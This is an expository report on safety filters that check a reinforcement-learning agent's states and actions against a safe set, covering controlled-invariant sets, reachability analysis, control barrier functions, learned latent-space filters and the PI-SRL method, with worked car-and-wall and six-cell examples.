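# Safety filters that check a learning agent's states against a pre-specified safe set

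## What a safety filter does and what a safe set is

A safety filter checks a decision-making agent's actions before they are carried out. It passes on harmless actions and replaces those that would lead to disaster. Filters commonly tell the two apart using a safe set, which is a list or formula, fixed in advance, that defines the acceptable situations. Engineers use such filters on aircraft, cars and walking robots. Researchers also use them with agents that learn by trial and error, where the filter has to work from the start, before the agent has learned anything.

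One such filter rescued an F-16 fighter over Arizona in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system needed a way to tell that the aircraft was close to the point of no return and a manoeuvre for getting away from it, but no theory of what the pilot was doing.

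### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from experience. At each moment the agent is in some state, a full description of its situation. For a car on a straight road that ends at a wall, the state can be just the distance to the wall and the speed. The agent takes an action (brake, coast, accelerate), moves to a new state, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent learns a task policy to earn the largest possible return. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

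At the start, the agent doesn't know which actions lead to high reward, so it has to explore. A common method, called ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that most such methods don't account for the risk of actions. An agent with no outside knowledge must enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad. In a board game, this only means losing a game, but a helicopter learning to hover this way has to crash first, and then it can't try again.

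An agent can still be dangerous after training, because the return is an average and a policy with the best average can occasionally produce a terrible outcome. García and Fernández therefore define safe reinforcement learning to cover the learning phase, the period of use afterwards, or both. The learning phase remains harder to protect. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, still list safety during training among the field's major challenges.

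### The car and the wall

Designers start from the failure set, the states that the agent must never enter. For the car, these are the states in which it has run into the wall. All other states make up the constraint set. Checking states against the constraint set alone is not enough, even though every state in it is free of failure, as the car example shows.

Suppose the car drives straight at the wall, cannot steer away, and can brake at 5 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second it needs v/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres, or 40 metres from 20 m/s. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is still in the constraint set because it has hit nothing, but even with the brakes fully on it will strike the wall at 10 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) presents this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that violates no constraint now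 can lead to a state from which catastrophe is unavoidable.

The exact dividing line is v²/10. Call the gap d and the margin m = d − v²/10. Under full braking m stays constant, because each metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre. Gentler braking reduces m, and no action increases it while the car is moving forward. A car with a margin of zero or more can therefore stop m metres short of the wall by braking fully, if just touching the wall counts as a successful stop. A car with a margin of −10, like the one at 30 metres, would need another 10 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle with a braking power of one unit, and they call the states between the boundary and the wall inevitable collision states.

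From any state with m ≥ 0, the car can always stay among such states. A set with this property is called controlled-invariant, which means that every state in it has at least one action guaranteed to keep the next state in the set. The guarantee has to account for uncertainty. If a wet road could cut the braking to 4 m/s², the action has to work on the wet road too, and the gap needed at 20 m/s rises from 40 metres to 50.

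Many controlled-invariant sets avoid the failure set. The states in which the car is parked form one, since a parked car can stay parked. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes that some customers may return a robot that keeps itself safe this way. A more useful set is the maximal safe set, the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. It is unique because the union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant. For the car, it consists of the states with d ≥ v²/10 and the states in which the car is backing away from the wall.

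The safe set is whatever set of states the designers give the filter, and nothing guarantees that they chose well. A rule that requires 60 metres at 20 m/s excludes states from which the car could easily stop. A formula that assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² requires only 25 metres at that speed, so it admits the doomed car at 30 metres. Terminology also varies across the literature. Hsu and colleagues reserve "safe set" for a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for what this report calls the constraint set, which includes doomed states. Eisele and colleagues likewise call every non-failure state safe, and use "viable" for states from which the agent can keep avoiding failure.

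### From safe states to safe policies

A safe set determines which actions and policies are safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action in a state of the maximal safe set as safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set. A policy is safe if it picks only safe actions in all states of the set. The same construction defines a safe policy set for any controlled-invariant set.

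The car is travelling at 20 m/s. Once a second, it sets its acceleration to any value from −5 to +5 m/s² and holds it for the full second.

| Gap to the wall | Safe actions for the next second |
|---|---|
| 100 m | All of them. Full acceleration leaves 77.5 m at 25 m/s, where the car needs 62.5 m |
| 60 m | Coasting or braking. Coasting leaves exactly the 40 m it needs |
| 40 m | Full braking only |
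| 30 m | None |

The agent can take any action when it is far from the wall, but it must brake as hard as it can at the edge of the safe set. The safe policy set therefore includes very different policies, such as one that approaches the wall slowly from far away and one that drives fast to the edge of the set and then brakes as hard as it can. The reward determines which is better.

With this construction, the filter also needs to check only the next state to keep the car safe at every future step. If the car starts inside the set and each action keeps the next state inside, the car stays inside indefinitely. This reasoning depends on the set being controlled-invariant. If the designers had used the constraint set instead, the filter could have approved every step until no acceptable action was left.

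### Monitor, fallback and two kinds of check

A safety filter puts this into practice while the agent runs. Hsu and colleagues describe it as two functions, monitoring and intervention, backed by a fallback policy. The monitor checks for a threat, and if there is one, the filter intervenes by replacing the agent's action. The fallback policy is a trusted rule that keeps the agent safe or brings it back to safety. For the car, this rule is full braking. Some filters switch to the fallback completely, while others search for the permitted action closest to the one the agent chose.

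Eisele and colleagues describe a filter more abstractly, as a map from the set of all policies into the set of safe ones. This makes filters attractive for learning agents, whose policies change constantly and are close to random at first. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for any primary controller, so engineers do not have to verify the filter again each time the controller changes. They still have to trust the filter's model of how the vehicle responds, because a bad model invalidates the guarantee.

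The least intrusive filter overrides an action only if it would take the agent out of the maximal safe set at the next step. Hsu and colleagues call this filter perfect, and Oh and colleagues have proved that an agent trained under it can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. Nobody can compute the maximal safe set for most robots of practical interest, so working filters use smaller or approximate sets.

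Filters also differ in when they check. A visited-state check tests the state the agent has already reached, and the fallback takes over if that state is outside the safe set. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, based their algorithm PI-SRL on such a check, with a predefined baseline policy that acts whenever the agent is in an unfamiliar state. A proposed-action check predicts which states could follow the action the agent is about to take, and blocks the action if any of them is unacceptable. Kim and colleagues review filters that do this by simulating the agent's policy briefly and then the fallback. These filters let the agent proceed only if the whole predicted path avoids failure and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

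The visited-state check needs no prediction, only a way to compare the present state with the safe set. But it detects a bad action only after the agent has taken it. If one action can carry the agent from inside the safe set to a state like the car's at 30 metres, the fallback takes over too late to help. The check is therefore reliable only where the safe set stops far enough short of the real edge that the fallback can still recover from one step outside the set. A proposed-action check can work right up to the edge, provided its predictions are good.

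### Why a limit on expected cost is weaker

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses no filter. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the formal version of the setting above, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities for what happens next.) The constrained version adds a cost, for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget b. The agent then seeks the policy with

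highest expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ b.

A constraint on the expected number of collisions still allows some collisions. If the limit is 0.001 per drive, a policy that crashes once in a thousand drives satisfies it, even though it will crash about ten times over 10,000 drives. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes this requirement from two others. A hard constraint must hold at every time step. A chance constraint requires the agent to stay in the safe set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Many algorithms for constrained processes satisfy neither of these two requirements.

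Setting the budget to zero would close the gap in theory, and Oh and colleagues note that their zero-failure requirement is a limiting case of the constrained model. But during training, an agent that learns about costs only by incurring them has to crash to discover where crashes happen. Oh and colleagues tested Constrained Policy Optimization, an established method of this family, in a simulated driving task where a car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or crossing a wall. It committed more violations within the training budget than an ordinary learner with no explicit constraint. This was partly because it learned much more slowly. The ordinary learner also had an incentive to avoid violations, since each one ended the episode and cut off any further reward.

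Expected-cost methods are still useful because they don't need a safe set, which nobody knows how to specify for many tasks. When failures do little harm, a low failure rate may be enough. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A safety filter's guarantee is stricter, but it covers only the failures that the designers listed, under the operating conditions they assumed.

### Where the idea came from

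*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the condition under which a moving system never leaves a given region. If a function h is positive inside the region and zero on its edge, the system stays in the region exactly when h is not falling at any point of the edge. (For the car, h is the margin m, and full braking holds it steady.) Bony and Brezis rediscovered the condition around 1970. Nagumo's systems had no controls, but viability theory later added the choice of action, and with it the controlled-invariant set, a region in which some choice of actions can keep the system.

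Reinforcement learning researchers reached a similar idea through a practical problem. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted to let an agent explore the controls of an industrial plant without wrecking it. Such plants usually already have a dependable but unremarkable controller, and the team proposed using it as the backup whenever exploration reached unknown states, provided that it acted safely. They called a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow.

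Their test case, a simplified gas turbine, shows how hard such states can be to recognize. More fuel means more power and more reward, but at each step the vibration in the combustion chamber is multiplied by twice the fuel level, and the agent can cut the fuel by only 0.05 per step. At a fuel level of 0.95 and a vibration of 0.5, the simulation's formula gives a reward of about 3.6, almost the highest obtainable. Even if the agent starts cutting fuel at once, which keeps the vibration as low as possible, it needs nine steps to get down to 0.5, where the growth stops. By then the vibration has risen more than seventeenfold and the reward has dropped below −1, the level that Hans and colleagues defined as fatal.

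## Writing down the safe set and checking that it can be kept

Designers list the failures, choose the variables that describe a state, and bound the disturbances. Then they compute or propose a safe set and prove that from every state in it, some action will keep the agent inside despite any disturbance within those bounds. They can't define the set just by excluding states that look bad, because a turbine may show no visible sign that failure has become unavoidable.

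### Failures, variables and disturbances

Designers usually turn the list of failures into a margin function ℓ, which gives every state a number. The number is negative if the state is a failure and grows with the distance from failure. For the car, ℓ can be the gap to the wall. Other failures are harder to express. Krasowski (2024) observes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that people understand "never collide" intuitively but often find it tedious to specify formally. Safe driving also means obeying many traffic rules. If designers define a collision too loosely, standing still may be the only action they can verify as safe at an urban junction.

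The state variables have to include everything that the next state depends on. For the car, the gap alone is not enough, because 30 metres is ample at 10 m/s but too short at 20 m/s. Leaving out a variable makes the predictions wrong, but each extra variable increases the computation needed later.

Disturbances are influences the agent does not control, such as wind, a slippery road or other drivers. Designers specify which ones are possible, since an action guaranteed to be safe has to work against all of them. According to Krasowski, engineers can often estimate a model of their own vehicle from recorded trips, but the future movements of other road users are much more uncertain. If a disturbance has no upper limit, designers can only give a probability of staying safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter works from an estimate of the state, so that estimate needs justified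 error bounds too.

### Pruning on six cells

A robot stands on a row of six cells. Cell 6 is a cliff. Cells 4 and 5 are ice, where the robot slides one cell towards the cliff whatever it does. Cells 1 to 3 are firm ground, where the robot can stand still or step to a neighbouring cell.

The pruning algorithm starts from the constraint set and repeatedly deletes the states from which no action is sure to stay in what remains. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, credit it to Bertsekas and write it as

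R₀ = X,  Rᵢ₊₁ = pre(Rᵢ) ∩ X.

Here X is the constraint set, and pre(R) contains every state with at least one action that leads into R under all possible disturbances.

| Round | Cells left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Cell 6 is a failure |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | From cell 5 the robot slides over the cliff |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | From cell 4 it slides to cell 5, which is gone |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | On firm ground it can stand still, so nothing changes |

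When a round deletes no states, every remaining state has an action that is sure to stay in the set, so the set is controlled-invariant. It is also the largest such set inside X, as *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) proves for one class of systems with finitely many states. If K is any controlled-invariant set inside X, each state in K has an action that stays in K. As long as all of K is still there, the next round therefore cannot delete any of it, so the final set contains K. The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many states and every round except the last deletes at least one.

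Disturbances can restrict which actions are safe or leave no safe set at all. Suppose a gust can push the robot up to one cell further towards the cliff after each move. Cells 1 to 3 remain after pruning, but the only safe action in cell 3 is now to step back. If the gust can push the robot two cells, pruning deletes every cell, so no safe set exists.

Pruning is harder with continuous variables such as position and speed. According to *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016), pre(R) is very difficult to compute exactly when the dynamics are nonlinear, and the rounds may never end. Stopping early doesn't help, because an unfinished set generally cannot be kept. For example, after one round on the six cells, the set still contains cell 4.

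Rungger and Tabuada solve the second problem for linear systems by counting an action only if it takes the system to a state inside the remaining set and at least a distance ρ from its edge. Once a round trims no more than ρ from the set, this margin covers what was trimmed, and the designers can stop with a controlled-invariant set. The margin excludes some safe states near the edge. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) achieves something similar for nonlinear systems by working at a fixed precision, which guarantees that the algorithm finishes and that the system can be kept inside the resulting set.

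All these methods need a model of how actions change the state. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, instead estimate the effect of actions from recorded transitions. They keep a state if some policy holds the agent in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their estimates are cautious, so that with a chosen confidence the result contains only states that meet this test. This guarantee applies to a set fixed in advance, so designers who use the same data to search for the set and to certify it need a further argument.

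### Reachability value functions

Pruning gives each state a yes or a no. Reachability analysis, also called Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, gives it a number V(s), the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it starts in s and does its best to avoid failure. In discrete time the value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) },

where a is the action, d the disturbance and s′ the state that follows. The smallest margin occurs either now or later, which explains the outer minimum. The maximal safe set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0.

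For the six cells, let ℓ be 5 minus the number of the cell.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| V | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Starting with V = ℓ and applying the equation repeatedly gives V. The cliff's −1 spreads to cell 5 in the first sweep and to cell 4 in the second, in the same order that pruning deleted them. For the car, V is the stopping margin m = d − v²/10 from the previous section.

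In continuous time the equation becomes a differential one. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, state it as

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − ℓ } = 0,  with H = maxₐ min_d ∇V · f(s, a, d).

Here τ is the time left in the period under study, f gives the speed and direction in which the state moves, and ∇V lists the slopes of V in each variable. H is the fastest rate at which the agent can raise V against the worst disturbance. V never exceeds the present margin ℓ, and where it is below ℓ, it changes with τ at the rate H.

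The minimum over d comes after the maximum over a, so the disturbance may respond to the agent's action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that for any control a pilot chooses, one of the possible winds will be the worst, even though the wind does not react to the pilot. The paper applies this to two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The actual unsafe set contains the states in which the aircraft are already too close, and the effective unsafe set contains the states from which the second aircraft could force them too close, however well the first one flies.

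This method needs a model, a margin function and bounds on the actions and disturbances, but nobody has to guess the safe set. It also provides a fallback policy, which chooses the action that maximises V. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, a million for three and a trillion for six. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than six variables, but a common model of a quadrotor drone has 13.

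Neural networks can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 variables. But a network solves the equation only approximately, and wherever its V is too high, it may classify doomed states as safe. Givens and colleagues therefore bias their network towards underestimating V. They train it to solve a shifted equation whose exact solution is never above the true V and at most ετ below it, where ε is a margin they choose. On four systems with 3 to 13 variables, their network classified fewer doomed states as safe than two earlier methods did. This still doesn't prove safety, because a proof would require a bound on the network's error at every state, and a finite sample of states gives only a probabilistic estimate.

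### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function starts from a proposed set. The designers write a smooth function h that is zero or positive on the set and negative outside it. Ames and colleagues call h a control barrier function if at every state some available action achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, h must not fall, which is Nagumo's condition again. Further inside, h may fall, but more slowly the closer the agent is to the edge.

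With acceleration a, the car's margin changes at the rate dm/dt = −v(1 + a/5), so choosing h = m and α(m) = m/2 gives the condition v(1 + a/5) ≤ m/2. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when it is 100 metres from the wall. At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake at the full 5 m/s². Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set because it leaves m unchanged. Using the gap alone as h would fail the test, because the gap shrinks at speed v whatever the driver does, and no action satisfies the condition when a moving car reaches the wall.

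Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. Under mild conditions on the set's shape, if any controller can keep the system in the set, then h passes the test there for some α. The test therefore doesn't reject sets that can be kept, but someone still has to find h. The method needs a model in which the action enters linearly. Checking the inequality at one state takes little computation even with many variables, so the method is practical for correcting actions as the agent runs. The proof, however, has to cover all states. If the designers can't do it with algebra and check a grid of states instead, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as in reachability analysis.

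### Growing the set from a safe stop

Designers can also begin with a small set that they know to be safe, such as the states in which the car is parked. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe the construction. Let F be the failure set and T a failure-free terminal set that the fallback policy never leaves. Starting from x₀ = x, the fallback policy runs for H steps and produces the states x₁ to x_H. The recoverable set is

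C = { x : x₀, …, x_H are all outside F, and x_H is in T }.

C can be kept because one step of the fallback policy from any state in C leads to another state in C. The path from the new state is the old path without its first state, plus one more step that stays in T.

The car needs four one-second steps of full braking to stop from 20 m/s, so H must be at least 4. With H = 3, the car would still be moving at 5 m/s after the last step, so C would leave out every state at 20 m/s, even one a kilometre from the wall.

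In the six-cell example, suppose T is cell 1 and the fallback policy is to walk away from the cliff. The first step adds cell 2 and the second adds cell 3, but further steps never add cell 4. Designers can stop after any step and still have a set that can be kept, whereas pruning doesn't guarantee this until it finishes. Rungger and Tabuada note the same advantage for linear systems without disturbances.

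If the outcome is certain, testing a state takes only one simulated run of the fallback policy, so the computation grows with the complexity of the simulation and doesn't need an exponentially large grid. If there are disturbances, the designers have to bound all the paths that the policy could produce. The safe set also depends on which fallback policy they choose. If the car could also swerve, a set built on braking alone would leave out every state from which only swerving could keep the car safe.

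### Faults in a written set

Suppose a designer writes down the safe set for the six cells by hand.

If she writes {1, 2}, she omits cell 3, which is safe. The robot can stay in the set forever, but it can never collect a reward in cell 3.

Now suppose cell 2 contains a pit that nobody put on the list of failures. Pruning takes that list as given, so it leaves cell 2 in the set {1, 2, 3}. If the pit had been on the list, pruning would have returned {1, 3}, since the robot can stand still in either cell.

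The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has a different fault. Cell 4 is harmless in itself, but once the robot is there, it cannot be kept safe. A check on visited states would raise the alarm only at cell 5, which is too late.

Both cell 4 and the pit are wrongly admitted states. A proof of controlled invariance would reveal the error in admitting cell 4, but only if the ice is modeled correctly. If cell 4 is modeled as firm, pruning returns {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the proof holds for the model but not for the real cells. Designers who are unsure of their model have reason to assume weaker brakes or stronger gusts than they expect, because a wrongly admitted state can destroy the agent, which is worse than the reward it loses when a safe state is omitted.

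### When states are images

A robot that watches an open bag of sweets through a camera has no variable for "about to spill", and nobody has an equation for how the sweets will tumble. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned both the failure condition and the dynamics from data. They trained a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how actions will change that state. They replaced the margin function with a classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed, then approximated the reachability value function by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

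In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During a recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, in which the blocks had fallen. The value function classified failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20%. On a real arm lifting a bag of Skittles, it reduced spills from 11 to 4 in 15 lifts.

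The learned sets had the same kinds of faults as written ones. When the training data for a simulated car contained no right turns, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn could avoid a collision. When the team replaced the Skittles with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three varieties. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) examines a related problem, a world model whose training data never showed the robot entering the failure set. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

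Compression can also map a safe state and one from which failure is unavoidable to the same latent state, and a filter that reads only the latent state must then treat them alike. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works out when a proof about latent states also holds for the real system, and its answer is exact for linear systems. In its experiments, 59 of 60 learned encoders kept a cart on its track, but good test performance evidently does not ensure that an encoder can support a proof. The estimated safety bound was informative for 29 of 30 encoders trained to preserve safety information and for none of the 29 plain ones.

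A statistical guarantee is still possible with conformal calibration, which Mootz and colleagues use to set the filter's threshold from hazardous actions held out from the network's training. A new hazardous action then gets through with probability at most δ, and 19 examples are enough for δ = 5%. But this bound is an average over possible calibration samples, and it requires the hazards the filter meets in use to resemble those in the sample. It also applies to each proposal separately, so an agent that keeps proposing hazardous actions may eventually get one through.

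### When states are text

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied reachability to agents built on language models. They fine-tuned a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to estimate the value function from written descriptions. The margin function measured real outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than the wording.

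In one text-based task, a shopping agent had to get a cart under $50 before checkout but could remove at most five items. A cart that would still cost more than $50 without its five most expensive items is doomed, even though no money has been spent. The trained model succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model.

In a driving task with obstacles, the trained model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs using only a written description of the scene. The rate was 85.2% for a filter with access to the true state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. But the trained model classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its fallback policy failed to keep the car safe, so its learned safe set contained many states from which the fallback could not recover. The method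 also needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, which many text-based tasks lack.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more geometric approach and represents the safe set as a polytope, a region with flat faces, in the space of a language model's internal features. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) gives the formula as

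S = { z : φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K },

where z is the list of features and each pair φₖ, ξₖ defines one face. Training moves the faces until the safe samples lie inside and every unsafe sample is beyond at least one face. This gives the filter an explicit formula to check, but the training does not test whether any next action can keep the features inside. The polytope is therefore closer to a learned constraint set than to a controlled-invariant one, and it can contain the textual equivalent of cell 4.

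## Comparing visited states with those of a known safe policy

Designers who can't compute a safe set may still have a controller that works. For example, if a policy has flown a helicopter clumsily but without crashing for hours, the states it visited form a rough safe set that requires no model or list of failures. A filter can compare each state the learning agent reaches with these recorded states and return control to the old policy whenever the agent strays from them.

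This form of visited-state check began with Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), which García and Fernández first published in 2012. Their fallback policy, the baseline, has to demonstrate the task safely and guide the agent back from unfamiliar states. It should also be far from optimal so that the agent can improve on it.

### When a state counts as known

PI-SRL keeps a memory of cases. Each case holds a state, an action for that state and an estimate of the return that follows. When the agent arrives in a state s, the program measures its distance to every stored state sᵢ:

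d(s, sᵢ) = √[(s₁ − sᵢ₁)² + … + (sₙ − sᵢₙ)²],

where s₁ to sₙ are the state variables. This is ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean distance. The risk function looks only at the nearest case:

ρ(s) = 0 if the smallest d(s, sᵢ) is below θ, and 1 otherwise.

A state is known if ρ = 0 and unknown if ρ = 1. "Risk" here means unfamiliarity, so a harmless state that the baseline never visited scores 1. García and Fernández set the threshold θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline runs, so a state is known if it lies within about one average step of a stored state.

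The result of the comparison depends heavily on θ and on the units used to measure the state. Suppose the memory holds a single case, in which the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, and the agent then reaches one of two other states.

| Visited state | Gap needed to stop | Distance from the case, speed in m/s | Distance from the case, speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m, 20 m/s | 40 m (can stop) | 5 | 5 |
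| 50 m, 24 m/s | 57.6 m (will crash) | 4 | 14.4 |

With speed in m/s, no threshold classifies both states correctly, because the doomed state is closer to the safe policy's states than the other one is. A threshold of 3 rejects both, 4.5 admits only the doomed state, and 6 admits both. With speed in km/h, a threshold of 6 classifies both correctly, although the car and the road are the same.

Even after rescaling, the distance ignores direction, so slowing down counts as much as speeding up. A car at 50 metres and 16 m/s is safer than the stored case, but with speed in km/h it is also 14.4 away, so the filter rejects it. García and Fernández mention that a program could learn a better distance measure from data, but they don't pursue this and keep to tasks in which Euclidean distance had already worked.

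### Copying the baseline, then improving on it

In the first stage the agent starts with an empty memory and learns to imitate the baseline. In a known state it repeats the action of the nearest case. In an unknown state the baseline chooses the action, and the program stores the state and that action as a new case. If the memory exceeds a limit, the program deletes the cases the agent has used least.

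García and Fernández stored all 600,000 steps of 100 baseline flights of a simulated helicopter and had the agent always copy the nearest case, however distant. The agent still crashed continuously. No stored state matches the present one perfectly, so the copied action is always slightly wrong. These errors add up and take the helicopter into states far from any in the record, where the nearest case is a poor guide. With the threshold, the baseline takes over in those states and the agent adds its response to the memory. The agent could then fly without crashing using a memory limited to 49,735 cases.

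The second stage looks for something better than the baseline. The program first estimates a value V for each case by averaging the returns that followed it. The agent then explores by this rule:

- In a known state, it takes the stored action plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known one.

After an episode, the program updates the memory only if the total reward came within 5% of the best so far. For each known state in such an episode it computes

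δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step and s′ the next state. A positive δ means that the noisy action did better than expected, so it replaces the stored one, and V(s) rises by a fraction of δ. States in which the baseline had to act join the memory as new cases.

The first stage produces a safe set before exploration starts, and the second stage updates it. This lets the agent discover new routes, but if the agent comes close to a failure and still scores well, the filter will treat the states near that failure as known next time.

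### Four experiments

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four increasingly complex simulations. The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000 because each depends on its task's units and step sizes.

| Task | State variables | Action variables | θ | Limit on cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 207 |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 12,572 |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 | 4 | 0.3 | 49,735 |
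| Business management | 12 | 10 | 100 | 513 |

In the parking task, a car moving at a constant 1 m/s had to steer round an obstacle into a garage. The baseline took the longer way round and earned 4.75 per attempt, which would total about 2,375 over 500 attempts. With noise of σ = 0.0009, the agent had no collisions but hardly improved. With σ = 0.09, it found the shorter way and earned 3,053, but had 78.8 collisions on average. Increasing the noise tenfold from there led to more collisions and less reward.

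The pole-balancing agent pushed a cart to keep a pole upright for 10,000 steps. It failed if the pole tilted by more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre of its track. Here too, the return rose with σ up to a point, after which more noise only added failures.

The helicopter had to hover at a fixed point in varying wind. Its returns are penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better. The baseline averaged −78,036 per flight. With σ = 0.0009 the agent flew 5,000 episodes without a crash and averaged about −36,000. With σ = 0.009 it averaged about −15,100 and crashed occasionally. An evolutionary method that had won the helicopter event of a 2009 competition did slightly better, at about −14,300, but crashed significantly more often.

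In the business simulator, the agent ran a company against five programmed rivals for 52 rounds, setting prices, advertising and eight other quantities. It went bankrupt if it lost more than 10% of its net assets. Low and medium noise caused no bankruptcies. High noise gave the best return of any method tested but caused a few bankruptcies. García and Fernández also ran a method that learns from past failures how likely each state is to lead to failure. There were too few bankruptcies in 100 episodes for it to learn anything about them. PI-SRL avoids this problem because it can recognise an unfamiliar state without any examples of failure.

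The helicopter result is the most encouraging of the four because the agent more than halved the baseline's penalty without crashing. But someone has to find the right σ. García and Fernández suggest starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great. On a real helicopter, that search could cause crashes. García and Fernández also say PI-SRL is completely safe only if it stops after the first stage.

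The quality of the starting policy also matters. When García and Fernández began the second stage with a policy that crashed occasionally, the agent crashed more often early on but still became nearly optimal. When they began with one that crashed on almost every flight, the agent improved somewhat and then plateaued.

### Are nearby states equally safe?

PI-SRL treats all states within θ of a stored state the same way. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues object in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that nearby states may not be similarly safe. In the example of the robot on six cells, if the memory contains cell 3, any threshold above one cell also admits the doomed cell 4.

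García and Fernández had already largely conceded this point by restricting PI-SRL to tasks in which nearby states call for similar actions and similar actions have similar effects. Their follow-up, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the restriction to reasonably smooth problems but replaces the 0/1 risk with one that rises continuously with distance from the known states. This removes the jump at θ, but the doomed car in the table above still gets a lower risk than the other car because it is closer to the stored case.

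The assumption can be made precise for smooth problems, where the stopping margin changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance between two states. If a stored case has margin m, every state within θ of it has a margin of at least m − Lθ, so a threshold of m/L or less admits no doomed states. The stored car at 50 metres and 20 m/s has a margin of 10 metres, and the nearest doomed state is about 2.3 away when position is measured in metres and speed in metres per second. A threshold of 2 would therefore be sound for this case, but one of 4.5 admits the doomed car. No positive threshold is sound for a case at the edge of the maximal safe set.

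This suggests giving each case its own threshold, large for cases far from danger and small for those close to it. PI-SRL uses one θ everywhere because the designers don't know the margins. If they did, they could check the margin directly and wouldn't need the distance.

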